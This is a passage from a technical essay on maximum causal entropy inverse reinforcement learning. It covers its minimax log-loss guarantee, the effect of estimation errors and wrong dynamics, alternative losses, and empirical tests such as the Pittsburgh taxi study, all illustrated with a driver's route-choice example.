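She also doesn't have to know the dynamics, because they enter the proof only through the forecaster's recursion and what actually happens on the road. (If the forecaster has the dynamics wrong, the V terms may not cancel.) In *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Mai and Jaillet (2021) write that, to their knowledge, existing inverse reinforcement learning methods all assume an expert who knows the dynamics with certainty. They argue that if the expert is unsure and therefore cautious, the recovered rewards will be inaccurate.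 This is a problem for interpreting the weights, but it doesn't affect the guarantee about the forecast.

The theorem does assume that the driver has no foresight. Suppose a traffic report tells her, before she leaves home, whether the motorway is jammed. She always takes it when it is clear, and she also takes it on 54% of jammed mornings and stays in the jam. These habits are strange, but her average delay is still 1.309. The forecast's expected loss, however, is 1.487 bits, well above the supposed maximum. She finds the motorway clear on 65% of the mornings she uses it, so the corrections for luck no longer average zero. Including the report in the state fixes this, because the forecaster then has the same information she does.

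In the opposite case, the agent sees less than the full state. The simulated mechanic in the 2010 paper learns about a car's hidden faults only through tests and repairs. Ziebart and colleagues let each action depend on the mechanic's observations and earlier actions, and average over the hidden faults to get the dynamics of the observations. The problem then has the form the theorem requires. They assume perfect recall, meaning the mechanic remembers any earlier observation that matters to a later decision.

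The guarantee also applies only to the total loss over the whole sequence. On the choice between the side road and the motorway alone, a forecast of equal odds has a loss of exactly 1 bit against every driver, while the MCE forecast's loss can reach 1.028 bits. That slightly higher loss on the first choice allows a lower worst-case loss on the two choices together. A modeler who cares about only one of the decisions has a different minimax problem, with a different solution.

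### Several agents at once

In a Markov game, several agents act and their joint actions affect the next state. If the forecaster knows the policies of all agents but one, the others are part of the dynamics that the remaining agent faces, and Theorem 3 applies unchanged. If all the policies are unknown, the feature constraints involve products of policies, so the problem is no longer convex. In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues fit one agent at a time while holding the others fixed, and they acknowledge that the resulting policies may not be optimal.

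Their 2011 paper instead assumes that the forecaster knows each agent's payoffs but not how the agents will play. Γ is now the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, each agent receives a recommended action, and none can expect to gain by doing something else if the others follow their recommendations. Traffic lights are the usual example, because a driver who sees red has good reason to stop when the other drivers have green. Ziebart and colleagues select the equilibrium with the highest causal entropy, which they call the maximum causal entropy correlated equilibrium. Extending Grünwald and Dawid's result, they state that this equilibrium minimizes worst-case log loss in predicting the agents' joint actions, if those actions come from some correlated equilibrium.

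They illustrate the one-step case with the game of Chicken. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can stay on course or swerve. If both stay, each gets 0. If only one stays, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The highest-entropy correlated equilibrium gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4, so its log loss is 2 bits whichever outcome occurs.

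Another equilibrium gives probability 1/3 to each outcome except the one in which both stay. If the drivers play that equilibrium, a forecaster who announces it has a loss of only 1.585 bits. If they play the equal-odds equilibrium instead, they both stay a quarter of the time. The forecaster gave that outcome probability zero, so the expected loss is infinite.

The extension to games reintroduces rationality as a condition on Γ. The single-agent theorem covers any driver with the right average delay, sensible or not, while the theorem for games covers only agents whose joint play is an equilibrium, but the forecaster doesn't need any averages from past behavior. Because an agent may do strictly worse by deviating, the constraints are inequalities, so the guaranteed loss is in general an upper bound rather than a constant.

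*Computational Rationalization* (2013) presents a version in which the forecaster also doesn't know the payoffs. It replaces equilibrium with a condition called strong rationality, imposed through features that measure regret, the amount a player could have gained by acting differently. The highest-entropy distribution that meets this condition has the smallest worst-case log loss, but only among forecasts that also meet the condition.

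## What does the guarantee cover when features and dynamics are only estimated?

The theorem assumes that the feature expectations and the dynamics are known, but a forecaster usually has to estimate both. Even when both are exactly right, the guarantee covers only a few averages, not the probability the model gives each event.

### Which questions the forecast can answer

On the coast road, the forecast (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) is certain to match the true average distance of 4/7 km per trip, and its expected log loss is certain to be 1.379 bits. Its probability of 1/7 for the 2 km route may be wrong, because the true probability can be anything from 0 to 2/7.

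*Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald 2013, first presented in 2000) proves that all members of Γ agree on the average of a quantity exactly when it is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. For example, they agree on the average fuel bill if fuel costs $3 plus 50 cents per kilometer of coast road, but not on the average toll if only the 2 km route charges one. Anyone could work out the average fuel bill without maximizing entropy, so Grünwald singles out the forecast's own log loss, V − θ·f, as the only nontrivial case. A forecaster who treats the forecast's probabilities as true will correctly estimate how well they predict, even if they are false, but she may misjudge other forecasts. She would put the expected loss of the rival forecast (5/8, 1/8, 1/4) at 1.530 bits, when it could be anything from 1.056 to 2.005.

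*Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) builds a general theory from this idea. A distribution is safe for predicting a quantity if, for every possible truth in a stated set, its predictions are as good on average as they would be if the distribution were true. There are degrees of safety. The coast-road forecast is safe for the average number of kilometers but not for the number itself. That would require the forecast to give the right average for every function of the number. For instance, the forecast gives 6/7 as the average of the square of the number, but the true average can be anything from 4/7 to 8/7.

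A forecast can also meet its guarantee overall but have a higher expected loss in a particular situation than its probabilities imply. For the choice in a motorway jam, the MCE probabilities imply an expected loss of 0.918 bits. The actual expected loss is 0.585 bits for a driver who never stays in a jam and 1.585 bits for one who always does, although both have the same expected loss of 1.209 bits over the whole morning.

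A safe forecast can still be of little use. Grünwald gives the example of a weather forecaster in the Netherlands who announces a 50% chance of rain every day, which is roughly right on average. He would like every statistical analysis to come with a "safety statement" listing the inferences it supports, although he concedes that his theory is still too complicated for that. For an MCE model, the statement would list only the matched averages and the total log loss, for behavior with the stated averages under the stated dynamics.

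### When the averages are wrong

Suppose the driver's true feature expectations are c′, but the forecaster fitted the model to c. The V terms cancel as before, so the expected loss is V(start) − θ·c′. It has shifted by exactly

−θ·(c′ − c)

If the coast-road driver really averages 5/7 km, the forecaster's expected loss is 1.522 bits instead of 1.379. Most of that increase arises because drivers with a higher average are harder to predict. A forecaster who knew the right average would fit a weight of −0.638 and still have an expected loss of 1.495 bits. Using the wrong average adds only 0.026 bits. If the true average is below 4/7 km, the loss is lower than the forecaster thinks.

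An error in a feature can matter a lot if the feature is heavily weighted, but hardly matters if the weight is near zero. So the forecaster can use the weights to calculate how sensitive the guarantee is to errors in each feature before knowing how large those errors are.

### Planning for a range of averages

Now suppose the forecaster knows each average only to within a margin βᵢ, so that the true value lies between cᵢ − βᵢ and cᵢ + βᵢ. Nature may choose any driver whose averages fall in these ranges. For a forecast with weights θ, Nature's best choice is to lower each average that has a positive weight and raise each one that has a negative weight, as far as the ranges allow. The worst-case loss is then

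V(start) − θ·c + Σᵢ βᵢ|θᵢ|

If no policy reaches that combination of averages, this is an upper bound. Without the last term, minimizing over θ is the ordinary MCE fit. The last term is an L1 penalty, which statisticians often add to keep weights small. Here it is the loss added because the averages aren't known exactly.

To show that the result is robust Bayes, we have to compare it with every forecast, including those of a different form. Let π be the policy at the minimum. Raising θᵢ changes V(start) at a rate equal to π's average of feature i. At the minimum, that average must therefore equal cᵢ − βᵢ if θᵢ is positive and cᵢ + βᵢ if θᵢ is negative. If θᵢ is zero, the average lies between those two values, inclusive. So π is one of the drivers Nature may choose, and it is a worst case for its own forecast. Its worst-case loss is thus L(π, π), which is its causal entropy. By the information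 inequality, any other forecast q has at least this much loss against π, so its worst-case loss is at least as large.

*Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (Dudík, Phillips and Schapire, 2007) gives a unified account of how loosened constraints correspond to penalties. Ziebart and colleagues remark in their 2010 paper that an earlier version of this analysis extends to the causal setting, and the argument above is one way to extend it.

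In the coast road example, a recorded average of 4/7 km with a margin of 1/7 km gives a penalized weight of −0.638, the same as an exact average of 5/7 km. The table gives expected losses in bits.

| True average | Ordinary fit, weight −1 | Penalized fit, weight −0.638 |
|---|---|---|
| 3/7 km | 1.236 | 1.313 |
| 4/7 km | 1.379 | 1.404 |
| 5/7 km | 1.522 | 1.495 |

The penalized fit does slightly worse than the ordinary fit if the records are accurate and slightly better at the far end of the range. It also helps with the driver whose records never show her taking the coast road. The ordinary fit has no finite weight for her, but any margin above zero gives a finite weight and leaves every route some probability.

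If the margin is 3/7 km or more, the range includes 1 km, which is the average under equal odds, so the penalized weight is exactly zero. Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez (2020), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification*, point out that for a broad class of losses, features with poorly estimated averages similarly have little or no influence on the prediction. A zero weight is therefore weak evidence about preferences, because it may result from having too few records rather than from the driver's indifference.

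Many programs instead use a penalty on the squared weights, (λ/2)Σθᵢ². This also corresponds to a minimax game, in which nature may choose any averages c′ᵢ, but Σ(c′ᵢ − cᵢ)²/(2λ) is subtracted from the forecaster's log loss, which nature is trying to maximize. Here cᵢ are the recorded averages.

### How many trips are enough?

Mazuelas and colleagues also work out how wide the margins should be. With n independent examples and k features, all the true averages lie within the margins with probability at least 1 − δ if

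βᵢ = dᵢ √( (ln k + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

where dᵢ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible values of feature i. Coast-road distances run from 0 to 2 km, so a margin of 1/7 km at 95% confidence takes 362 trips. Extra features are cheap. Going from one feature to the taxi model's 22, with the same ranges, requires about 84% more trips for the same margins.

They then show that, with the same probability, the penalized forecast's expected loss exceeds the guarantee for exact averages by at most 2β Σ|θᵢ|, where β is the largest margin and the θᵢ are the weights that a forecaster with exact averages would fit. This term falls in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound can be very loose. If the true average is 4/7 km, the bound on expected loss after 362 trips is 1.664 bits, worse than the 1.585 bits from assigning equal odds.

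Their theorem is about single classifications. The formula for the margins also works for sequences if each trip counts as one example and its features are totals over the trip, but totals usually have wider ranges on longer trips. The trips must also be independent, which rules out a driver who never takes the same road three days running, even though the minimax theorem allows such a driver.

In *Approximate MaxEnt Inverse Optimal Control*, Huang, Farahmand and colleagues (2015) prove a bound for sequences with a squared penalty. If the forecaster can compute the recursion and the model's averages exactly, the extra penalized loss from estimating the averages falls in proportion to 1/n. This loss grows with the length of the sequence and with 1/λ, where λ is the weight of the penalty, so a lighter penalty requires more data. Huang and colleagues had to approximate the recursion because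 their states were body poses taken from video, and further terms in the bound cover the resulting errors.

### Averages that no policy can reach

If the dynamics are right, the driver's true averages are attainable because her own policy attains them, but averages from a few trips may not be. Suppose she took the motorway on all five recorded mornings and found it clear each time. Her recorded average delay is 0, but no policy has an average delay below 1 unit, the delay on the side road. Γ is therefore empty, and the theorem does not apply.

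The fitting algorithm still runs, but because the model's average delay is too high, it keeps lowering the weight on delay toward minus infinity. The forecast approaches certainty that she will take the side road, which she has never done. Choosing the weight that makes her recorded actions most probable instead pushes it toward plus infinity, as if she loved delays, because a driver who loves delays would always take the motorway. The two methods agree only when good and bad luck average out in the record, and here she had only good luck.

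The margins avoid both absurd results. With five mornings and delays between 0 and 4, the 95% margin is 2.43 units. The range then includes 1.44, the model's average delay when delay has no weight, so the penalized weight is zero. Five mornings aren't enough to tell whether she minds delays. A squared penalty also always gives a finite answer, and *Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends it partly for that reason. Ziebart and colleagues had a similar problem in their pursuit games, where an agent's observed totals could be impossible to achieve under the current estimates of the other agents' policies. Instead of the observed totals, they matched the totals expected under the model given the agent's recorded actions.

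Averages can also be unattainable because they come from a different environment. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner who watches an expert in one environment and acts in another. It states a condition on the rank of a matrix for some policy in the learner's environment to visit each state as often as the expert did. As stated, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the equations can have solutions that aren't probabilities. In the motorway example, taking the motorway with "probability" −2 and never staying in a jam solves the equation for an average delay of 0.

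### When the dynamics are wrong

An error in the dynamics damages the proof itself. The E[V(s′)] that each step subtracts comes from the model's dynamics, so it no longer equals the average V that the next step adds on real trips. The expected loss becomes

V(start) − θ·c′ + E[ Σₜ ( E_true[V(s′)] − E_model[V(s′)] ) ]

where c′ is the driver's averages under the true dynamics. The outer average runs over the states and actions of her real trips, so the loss again depends on where she goes.

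Suppose the motorway jams on 40% of mornings, not the 50% in the model, while the recorded average delay is still 1.309. V is 0 for a clear motorway and −2.415 for a jam, so each morning on the motorway adds 0.242 bits to the forecaster's expected loss. A driver who always takes the motorway and stays in 27% of her jams matches the recorded average, but the expected loss in predicting her is 1.451 bits instead of 1.209. The loss is higher because taking the risky route turns out better than in the model. If jams are more common than in the model, the correction is negative and the loss is below 1.209.

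The size of the correction at each step is at most half the total absolute difference between the two sets of next-state probabilities, times the gap between the highest and lowest V. On the motorway this limit is 0.1 × 2.415, and the correction for the driver above equals it. On long trips the gap in V tends to grow with the number of steps left, so the limit on the total correction can grow with the square of the trip's length.

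Viano and colleagues find similar growth in the loss of reward, as judged by the expert's reward function. They bound the loss caused by the mismatch at γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward per step, times the difference in dynamics. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, as on the motorway, the bound is 18 times the largest reward per step. Any two policies differ by at most 20 times that reward, so the bound rules out very little, but they show that in general it can't be improved. They also propose a variant of MCE that plans for the worst dynamics near the model's. It performs more steadily than the standard version in their experiments, which measure reward, not log loss.

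A forecaster can check for wrong dynamics by comparing the average loss on recorded trips with V(start) − θ·c. The two should be close if the dynamics are right. If a gap persists as the number of trips grows, either the dynamics are wrong or the driver knows something the model leaves out.

### A new environment

Now suppose roadworks raise the share of jammed mornings to 75%, and the forecaster knows this. The forecaster's dynamics are correct again, but there are no records since the change, so the driver's average delay under the new conditions is unknown. The theorem uses that average to define Γ, the set over which the forecast is robust, so the guarantee doesn't apply without it.

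Suppose a forecaster keeps the weight of −1 and reruns the recursion. In the resulting model, the driver takes the motorway with probability 0.363 and the average delay is 1.545. If that average is right, the expected loss is 1.195 bits. But the expected loss is the driver's actual average delay minus 0.349, and that average can be anywhere from 1 to 3, so the loss can be as high as 2.651 bits. A forecaster who discards the weight and maximizes causal entropy with no constraints has an expected loss of 1.423 bits against every driver, so by the minimax standard the records from the old road no longer help.

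A driver's average on the old road doesn't determine her average after the roadworks start, even if she keeps her habits. Drivers who averaged 1.309 on the old road and carry on as before will average between 1.619 and 1.774 on the new one, depending on how they used to divide their mornings. The model's figure of 1.545 is below that range. To expect it, the forecaster has to assume that the driver will adjust to the new jams according to the recursion, with the same weight on delay.

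## Why log loss, and why the worst case?

The MCE forecast depends both on measuring errors by log loss and on planning for the driver in Γ who makes the expected error largest. Other choices give different probabilities from the same average of 4/7 km of coast road per trip.

### The case for log loss

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can't lower her expected loss by announcing different ones. Log loss is proper by the information inequality. It is also *local*, meaning the loss depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the driver goes inland, the loss doesn't depend on how she divided the remaining probability between the two coast routes.

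With three or more outcomes, log loss is essentially the only smooth rule with both properties. Suppose the loss on outcome x is some function gₓ of q(x). If reporting the true probabilities p is optimal, the forecaster gains nothing by moving a little probability from one outcome to another, so p(x)·gₓ′(p(x)) must be the same for every outcome. With a third outcome, we can vary p(x) while holding the probability p(y) of another outcome fixed, so the product can't depend on p(x). Therefore gₓ is a multiple of −log plus a constant that can differ between outcomes.

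Log loss also equals code length and determines how fast a bettor's wealth grows, but many errors matter in ways it doesn't measure. Log loss is local, meaning it depends only on the probability assigned to what actually happened, so a forecaster who expected 1 km of coast road when the driver took 2 km scores no better for being close. If a navigation program has to suggest a single route, all that matters is whether the suggestion is right.

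The MCE guarantee doesn't extend to decisions based on the forecast. In the coast-road example, a program that relies on the MCE forecast (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) suggests the inland route every day. It is wrong on 43% of trips if the forecast is correct, but on 57% if the driver is at the (3/7, 4/7, 0) end of Γ. A program that randomly suggests the inland route with probability 2/3 and the 1 km route with probability 1/3 is wrong on 52.4% of trips for every driver in Γ, and no other rule has a better worst case.

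### Three standards, three forecasts

Grünwald and Dawid extend the minimax theorem to other losses by redefining entropy as the smallest expected loss that someone who knows p can achieve. For the Brier score, the sum of the squared errors, entropy is 1 − Σp(x)². For single guesses, it is 1 minus the highest probability. Under broad conditions, finding the member of Γ with the highest entropy for the chosen loss is the main step toward finding the robust decision.

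The Brier score on outcome x is a constant minus 2q(x). For the expected score to be the same for every driver in Γ, q(x) must decrease linearly with kilometers, whereas under log loss it decreases by a constant factor per kilometer. The linear distribution with a mean of 4/7 km is (0.548, 0.333, 0.119).

A third standard is log loss minus the part that no forecaster could have avoided. Statisticians call the remainder, the divergence D(p‖q), the forecaster's *regret*. Grünwald and Dawid consider it a natural loss for many statistical problems. Over Γ, regret is largest at the ends, and the forecast that makes it equal at both ends is about (0.584, 0.260, 0.156).

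| Forecast | Worst log loss (bits) | Worst Brier score | Worst regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss: (0.571, 0.286, 0.143) | 1.379 | 0.612 | 0.516 |
| Brier score: (0.548, 0.333, 0.119) | 1.498 | 0.575 | 0.635 |
| Regret: (0.584, 0.260, 0.156) | 1.443 | 0.635 | 0.457 |

The forecasts are close, but their meanings differ. Someone with a settled belief about the driver can use the same probabilities for every decision, whatever the loss. In *Robust probability updating* (2016), van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues call this a central feature of probability distributions and identify classes of problems in which minimax forecasts have it too. The coast road isn't in any of those classes, so the minimax forecast here is hard to interpret as a belief about the driver.

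The choice between log loss and regret matters more when the forecaster sees many trips by the same driver. A forecaster who announces (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) every day has the smallest worst-case total log loss, even among forecasters who may revise after each trip, because revising doesn't help against a driver who really has those probabilities. But if the driver's probabilities are (5/7, 0, 2/7), this forecaster's regret after 100 trips is about 52 bits, even though it would have been clear long before then that she never takes the 1 km route.

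A Bayesian might instead start with a flat prior over Γ, treating all values of c from 0 to 2/7 as equally likely. On the first day she also announces (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), but she then updates after every trip, and her regret for the same driver after 100 trips is only about 6 bits. If the driver's probabilities really are (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), updating adds about 1.7 bits to her total log loss. Someone with access to the individual trips has good reason to prefer her method, even though its worst-case log loss is slightly higher.

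### Other losses in sequence

*Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning* carries the Brier score over to sequences. Its entropy is the expected sum, over time steps, of ½(1 − Σπ(a|s)²). The resulting policy is

π(a | s) = max( Q(s, a) − τ(s), 0 )

with Q suitably scaled and the threshold τ(s) set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Any action whose Q falls below the threshold gets a probability of zero. The paper presents this as an advantage, because the MCE policy spreads some probability over actions that experts never take, and the total can become substantial when there are many actions.

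On the motorway with an average delay of 1.309, the difference is slight. The Brier version gives the driver a 45.7% chance of taking the motorway and a 35.3% chance of staying in a jam, compared with 46.4% and 33.3% under MCE. (The paper's printed formula requires the forecaster's policy to match the averages and leaves Nature free. In Grünwald and Dawid's game it is the other way round.)

The Brier score and log loss differ in how they penalize forecasts of zero probability. If the coast-road driver averaged 0.2 km, the robust Brier forecast would be (0.8, 0.2, 0). A driver who goes inland nine times in ten and otherwise takes the 2 km route has the same average. The forecast's expected Brier score for her is 0.24, below its worst case of 0.32, but its expected log loss is infinite because it gives the 2 km route zero probability. Whether a zero is acceptable depends on the consequences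 of relying on it.

*Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer* (Chen, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) allows any loss that compares the learner's state with the demonstrator's at each step and adds up the results. The learner can also have a different body from the demonstrator. For example, it may have to imitate a slower robot that can walk over barriers. The learner chooses a policy to minimize the loss, and an adversary chooses a policy for the demonstrator that maximizes it while matching the recorded feature averages.

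Lagrange multipliers replace those averages with one weight per feature, leaving an ordinary two-player game. There are far too many possible policies to list, so the algorithm starts with a few for each player and solves that small game. It then keeps adding each player's best reply to the other's current strategy until neither player can improve.

Chen and colleagues prove that if the true policy satisfies the constraints with probability at least 1 − α, the learner's expected loss exceeds the value of the game with probability at most α. They also prove that the learner's policy minimizes the loss when the features are rich enough that only the true policy satisfies the constraints. The second result doesn't show an advantage over MCE, because with such features the MCE forecast is also the true policy, and the learner could choose the best reply to it. The choice of loss matters when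 many policies satisfy the constraints.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Drivers don't choose their routes to make forecasts fail. Chen and colleagues concede that the demonstrator is unlikely to be as harmful to the learner as possible, but they defend assuming so by their theorems and by the wish to avoid unwarranted optimism. Van Ommen and colleagues likewise call their game fictional. They argue that it gives a forecaster who knows nothing about how Nature chooses, and doesn't want to assume anything, a limit on her expected loss that other methods may exceed.

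This reply shows that the guarantee holds without a hostile Nature, but it doesn't show that a forecaster should want it. Suppose she is 80% sure that the driver's probabilities are (5/7, 0, 2/7) and gives the other 20% to (3/7, 4/7, 0). Mixing the two in those proportions lowers her expected loss from 1.379 to 1.242 bits, but if the second set is correct, her expected loss is 2.048 bits. Keeping the minimax forecast makes sense if she doesn't trust her 80% or if a loss that high would be unacceptable.

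Van Ommen and colleagues also answer the charge of pessimism by noting that a Bayesian with a certain prior would choose their worst-case solutions. The flat prior over Γ is such a prior for the first coast-road trip. A problem appears when we compare forecasts made before and after the forecaster learns the average.

Before she learns the average, maximum entropy gives each route a probability of 1/3. Afterward, it gives the 1 km route z/(1 + z + z²), where z is the factor by which each kilometer multiplies the probability. This is 1/3 if the average is 1 km and lower otherwise, so she knows in advance that her probability for the 1 km route may fall but can't rise. A Bayesian's present probability must equal the expected value of her later probability, so she could agree with both forecasts only if she were already certain that the average was 1 km. Philosophers call this the Friedman–Shimony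 paradox. Grünwald and Dawid cite Seidenfeld (1986) and Uffink (1996) on the wider conflict between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating.

If the forecaster treats her probabilities as fair prices, the conflict costs her money. She pays 33.3 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the driver takes the 1 km route. After learning that the average is 4/7 km, she sells it back for 28.6 cents. She would have lost money on any other average except 1 km.

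One response is that updating goes wrong when the list of possibilities is too simple. Van Ommen and colleagues give the example of a fair die whose owner reveals only that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, when the only other possible message was {3, 4, 5, 6}. Dividing the probability equally among the four numbers ignores that a 3 or a 4 could have led to either message. The prediction that minimizes the worst-case expected log loss gives 1/3 each to 1 and 2, and 1/6 each to 3 and 4.

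The list of three routes is too simple in the same way, because "her average is 4/7 km" is a fact about the driver, not about any one trip. A Bayesian can add the missing possibilities by starting with a flat prior over all drivers. The Bayesian's probability for the 1 km route then falls from 1/3 to 2/7 on learning that the average is 4/7 km, but rises to 1/2 on learning that it is 1 km. This removes the sure loss, but the forecasts no longer agree with maximum entropy in general. A better defense of MCE is that its probabilities are moves in a game with a stated loss and should not be treated as prices for other bets.

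Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, objects to an earlier step, the way modelers turn data into constraints on probabilities. They usually set each expected value equal to the sample average. Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for this rule unsatisfactory and shows that other rules lead to very different probabilities. He adds that whether maximum entropy conflicts with Bayesian updating depends crucially on which rule is used.

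Treating a sample average as exact can change the forecast, as the coast road example shows. Suppose the forecaster knows only that seven trips included 4 km of coast road in total. The usual rule takes 4/7 km as the driver's true average and gives (0.571, 0.286, 0.143). The Bayesian with a flat prior over all drivers gives the same forecast if she also takes 4/7 km as the true average. If she takes it only as the average of those seven trips, she gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

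In *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Foley and Scharfenaker (2024) use observed trips in the likelihood, the probability of the data given each possible driver, and use knowledge of expected values to restrict the prior, exactly or approximately. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005) gives each estimated average a probability distribution that narrows as the sample grows, and carries this uncertainty through to the forecast. In the minimax approach, the margins βᵢ serve a similar purpose, as do the tolerances in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*. These methods largely answer Uffink's objection, but it still applies to a modeler who matches the averages of a few trips exactly.

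### How the modeler lists the actions

None of these repairs removes the dependence on the list of outcomes. Suppose a driver uses roads A and B equally often, and the only feature is whether she uses B. If the modeler lists two actions, A and B, equal probabilities match her average use of B, so the weight on B is 0. If the modeler instead lists B's two lanes as separate actions, and she uses each a quarter of the time, equal probabilities would put her on B two-thirds of the time. To match her average, the fit has to make each lane half as likely as A, which changes the weight on B to −1 bit even though her behavior is the same.

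Here the forecast for A and B stays the same because the feature fixes their shares. When the features don't fix the shares, the forecast changes too. Mai and colleagues consider three equally good routes, two of which share a road until just before the end. The MCE model gives each route a probability of 1/3, so the shared road gets 2/3. They argue that if the last stretch is negligible, we should expect 1/2 for the separate route and 1/4 for each of the others.

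Mai and colleagues' generalized causal entropy deals with this by multiplying the log loss in each state by a factor μ(s), and it can also add a constant for each state. In the three-route example, with the usual factor of 1 at the first choice and a factor μ at the final fork, the shared road gets probability 2^μ/(1 + 2^μ). This is 2/3 when μ is 1 and approaches 1/2 as μ approaches 0, when errors at the fork hardly count. Each set of factors has its own minimax guarantee, but Mai and colleagues learn the factors from recorded trips. How much each error counts then depends on the data, whereas a loss function should be justified by how much errors harm the person using the forecast.

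A more direct remedy is a *reference distribution* r, which states how probability should be divided before the features have any effect. The modeler minimizes the divergence from r instead of maximizing entropy, and the solution becomes

m(x) = r(x) · 2^(θ·f(x) − V)

In a sequence, r(a | s) multiplies the policy in the same way. If r is 1/2 for road A and 1/4 for each lane of B, the weight on B is 0 again. Ordinary maximum entropy uses an r that is equal for every option on the list, so leaving r out means choosing equal probabilities.

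The drawback is that r changes the problem the forecast solves, so the guarantee now applies to the forecast's log loss minus that of r. Grünwald and Dawid show that if r already has the exponential form in the same features, the forecast stays the same and only the weights shift, as they do for the two lanes. Otherwise the forecast changes too. On the coast road, the reference (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) gives the forecast (0.601, 0.227, 0.172), whose worst-case log loss is 1.54 bits instead of 1.379.

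That forecast is the right one if a bookmaker pays twice the stake on the inland route and four times the stake on each of the others. A bettor who splits her money according to (0.601, 0.227, 0.172) can expect to gain 0.035 doublings per trip whichever driver in Γ she faces. If she uses (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), she can expect to lose as much as 0.093 doublings per trip, depending on the driver. Van Ommen and colleagues prove that payoffs make no difference to the best strategy in their repeated betting game, but the bettor in that game knows each outcome's overall probability, while the bettor in the coast road example knows only an average.

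A bookmaker announces the payoffs, but for a driver the modeler has to choose the reference r. It could come from the layout of the roads, from other drivers, or from this driver's own records. Using her own records can leave nothing for the features to explain. In the two-lane example, the weight returns to 0 exactly when r matches how often she uses each lane.

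## How well do these models predict real behavior?

The minimax guarantee doesn't make a forecast accurate. If the modeler in the coast road example uses no features, the robust Bayes forecast is equal odds on the three routes, whatever the records show. How much an MCE model improves on equal odds depends on how well its features capture what guides the driver, and the modeler has to test it on new trips to find out.

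Researchers often report the results of such tests as *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the power of the average log loss per action in bits. It is the number of equally likely options that would be just as hard to predict, so a forecast that gives three routes equal probability has a perplexity of 3. The forecast (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) has a perplexity of 2.60 for every driver in Γ, while a forecaster who knew that a particular driver's probabilities were (5/7, 0, 2/7) would have a perplexity of 1.82.

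### Simulated agents

In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested the MCE model's predictions on two sets of simulated agents. They also ran a helicopter simulation, but it measured control rather than prediction. In the pursuit games, they drew each agent's utilities at random, then computed its optimal policy, assuming that it knew the other agents' utilities and future policies. They also randomized how many steps ahead each agent planned, which was the main reason its choices varied. Sometimes a fleeing agent helped its pursuer corner a more desirable target to avoid being caught itself.

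The paper shows the MCE model's advantage over the trajectory-level model only in a plot of perplexities and doesn't give its size in numbers. The paper's formula for perplexity omits the minus sign and the exponentiation, so it gives the average log probability.

The other test used the simulated mechanic, who tested or replaced parts of each car until its engine started. Ziebart and colleagues calculated the long-run value of each action under fixed weights, added random noise, and had the mechanic take the action with the highest total. They compared the MCE model with a Markov model that predicts each action from how often it has occurred before. The MCE model had a lower error rate and lower perplexity, even with a tenth of the training data. Its error rate soon fell to the minimum the mechanic's noise allowed.

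These agents were planners whose rewards were weighted sums of the model's own features, and the model was given the dynamics. The results show that a model with the right structure learns quickly, but not whether human behavior has that structure. Ziebart and colleagues didn't test this in their 2011 paper on games either, because they predicted computed equilibria of randomly generated games.

### Taxi drivers and time diaries

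The 2008 taxi study, whose model is equivalent to MCE on its deterministic road map, used human data. Ziebart and colleagues divided the drivers' GPS traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the models on a fifth of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403 trips, giving them each trip's origin and destination.

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
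|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum margin model's weights are fitted to make the recorded routes score better than all others by a clear margin, and the model gives no probabilities. The action-based model gives a turn a higher probability when the best route after it is better, so it uses an ordinary maximum where the maximum entropy model uses a soft one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that the maximum entropy model correctly predicted nearly 80% of paths. That figure is the average share of distance matched, and the model matched at least 90% of the distance on only about 53% of trips.

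If the logarithms are natural, the maximum entropy model typically gave the driver's actual route almost three times the probability that the action-based model did. Some of this advantage may be an artifact of how Ziebart and colleagues fitted the maximum entropy model. They fitted it over a limited class of reasonably good routes, and a model that spreads its probability over fewer routes can give each one more.

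All four models in the table plan routes using a reward or a cost, so the study can't show whether a reward is needed for good predictions. A year later, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, compared the maximum entropy model with Markov models that have no reward. The best Markov model matched 62.5% of route distance, while the maximum entropy model matched 82.6%. The maximum entropy model also had information about time of day, accidents and congestion, which probably helped. But even predicting the fastest route, with no learned preferences, matched 72.5%, more than the best Markov model.

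Frequency counts predict poorly here because drivers have so many possible destinations. The Pittsburgh network has about 900,000 turns from 300,000 road segments, which leaves about 600,000 probabilities to estimate for each destination, and the 2008 study had only about 1,850 training trips. A model that learns a weight on left turns can use the same weight for every destination.

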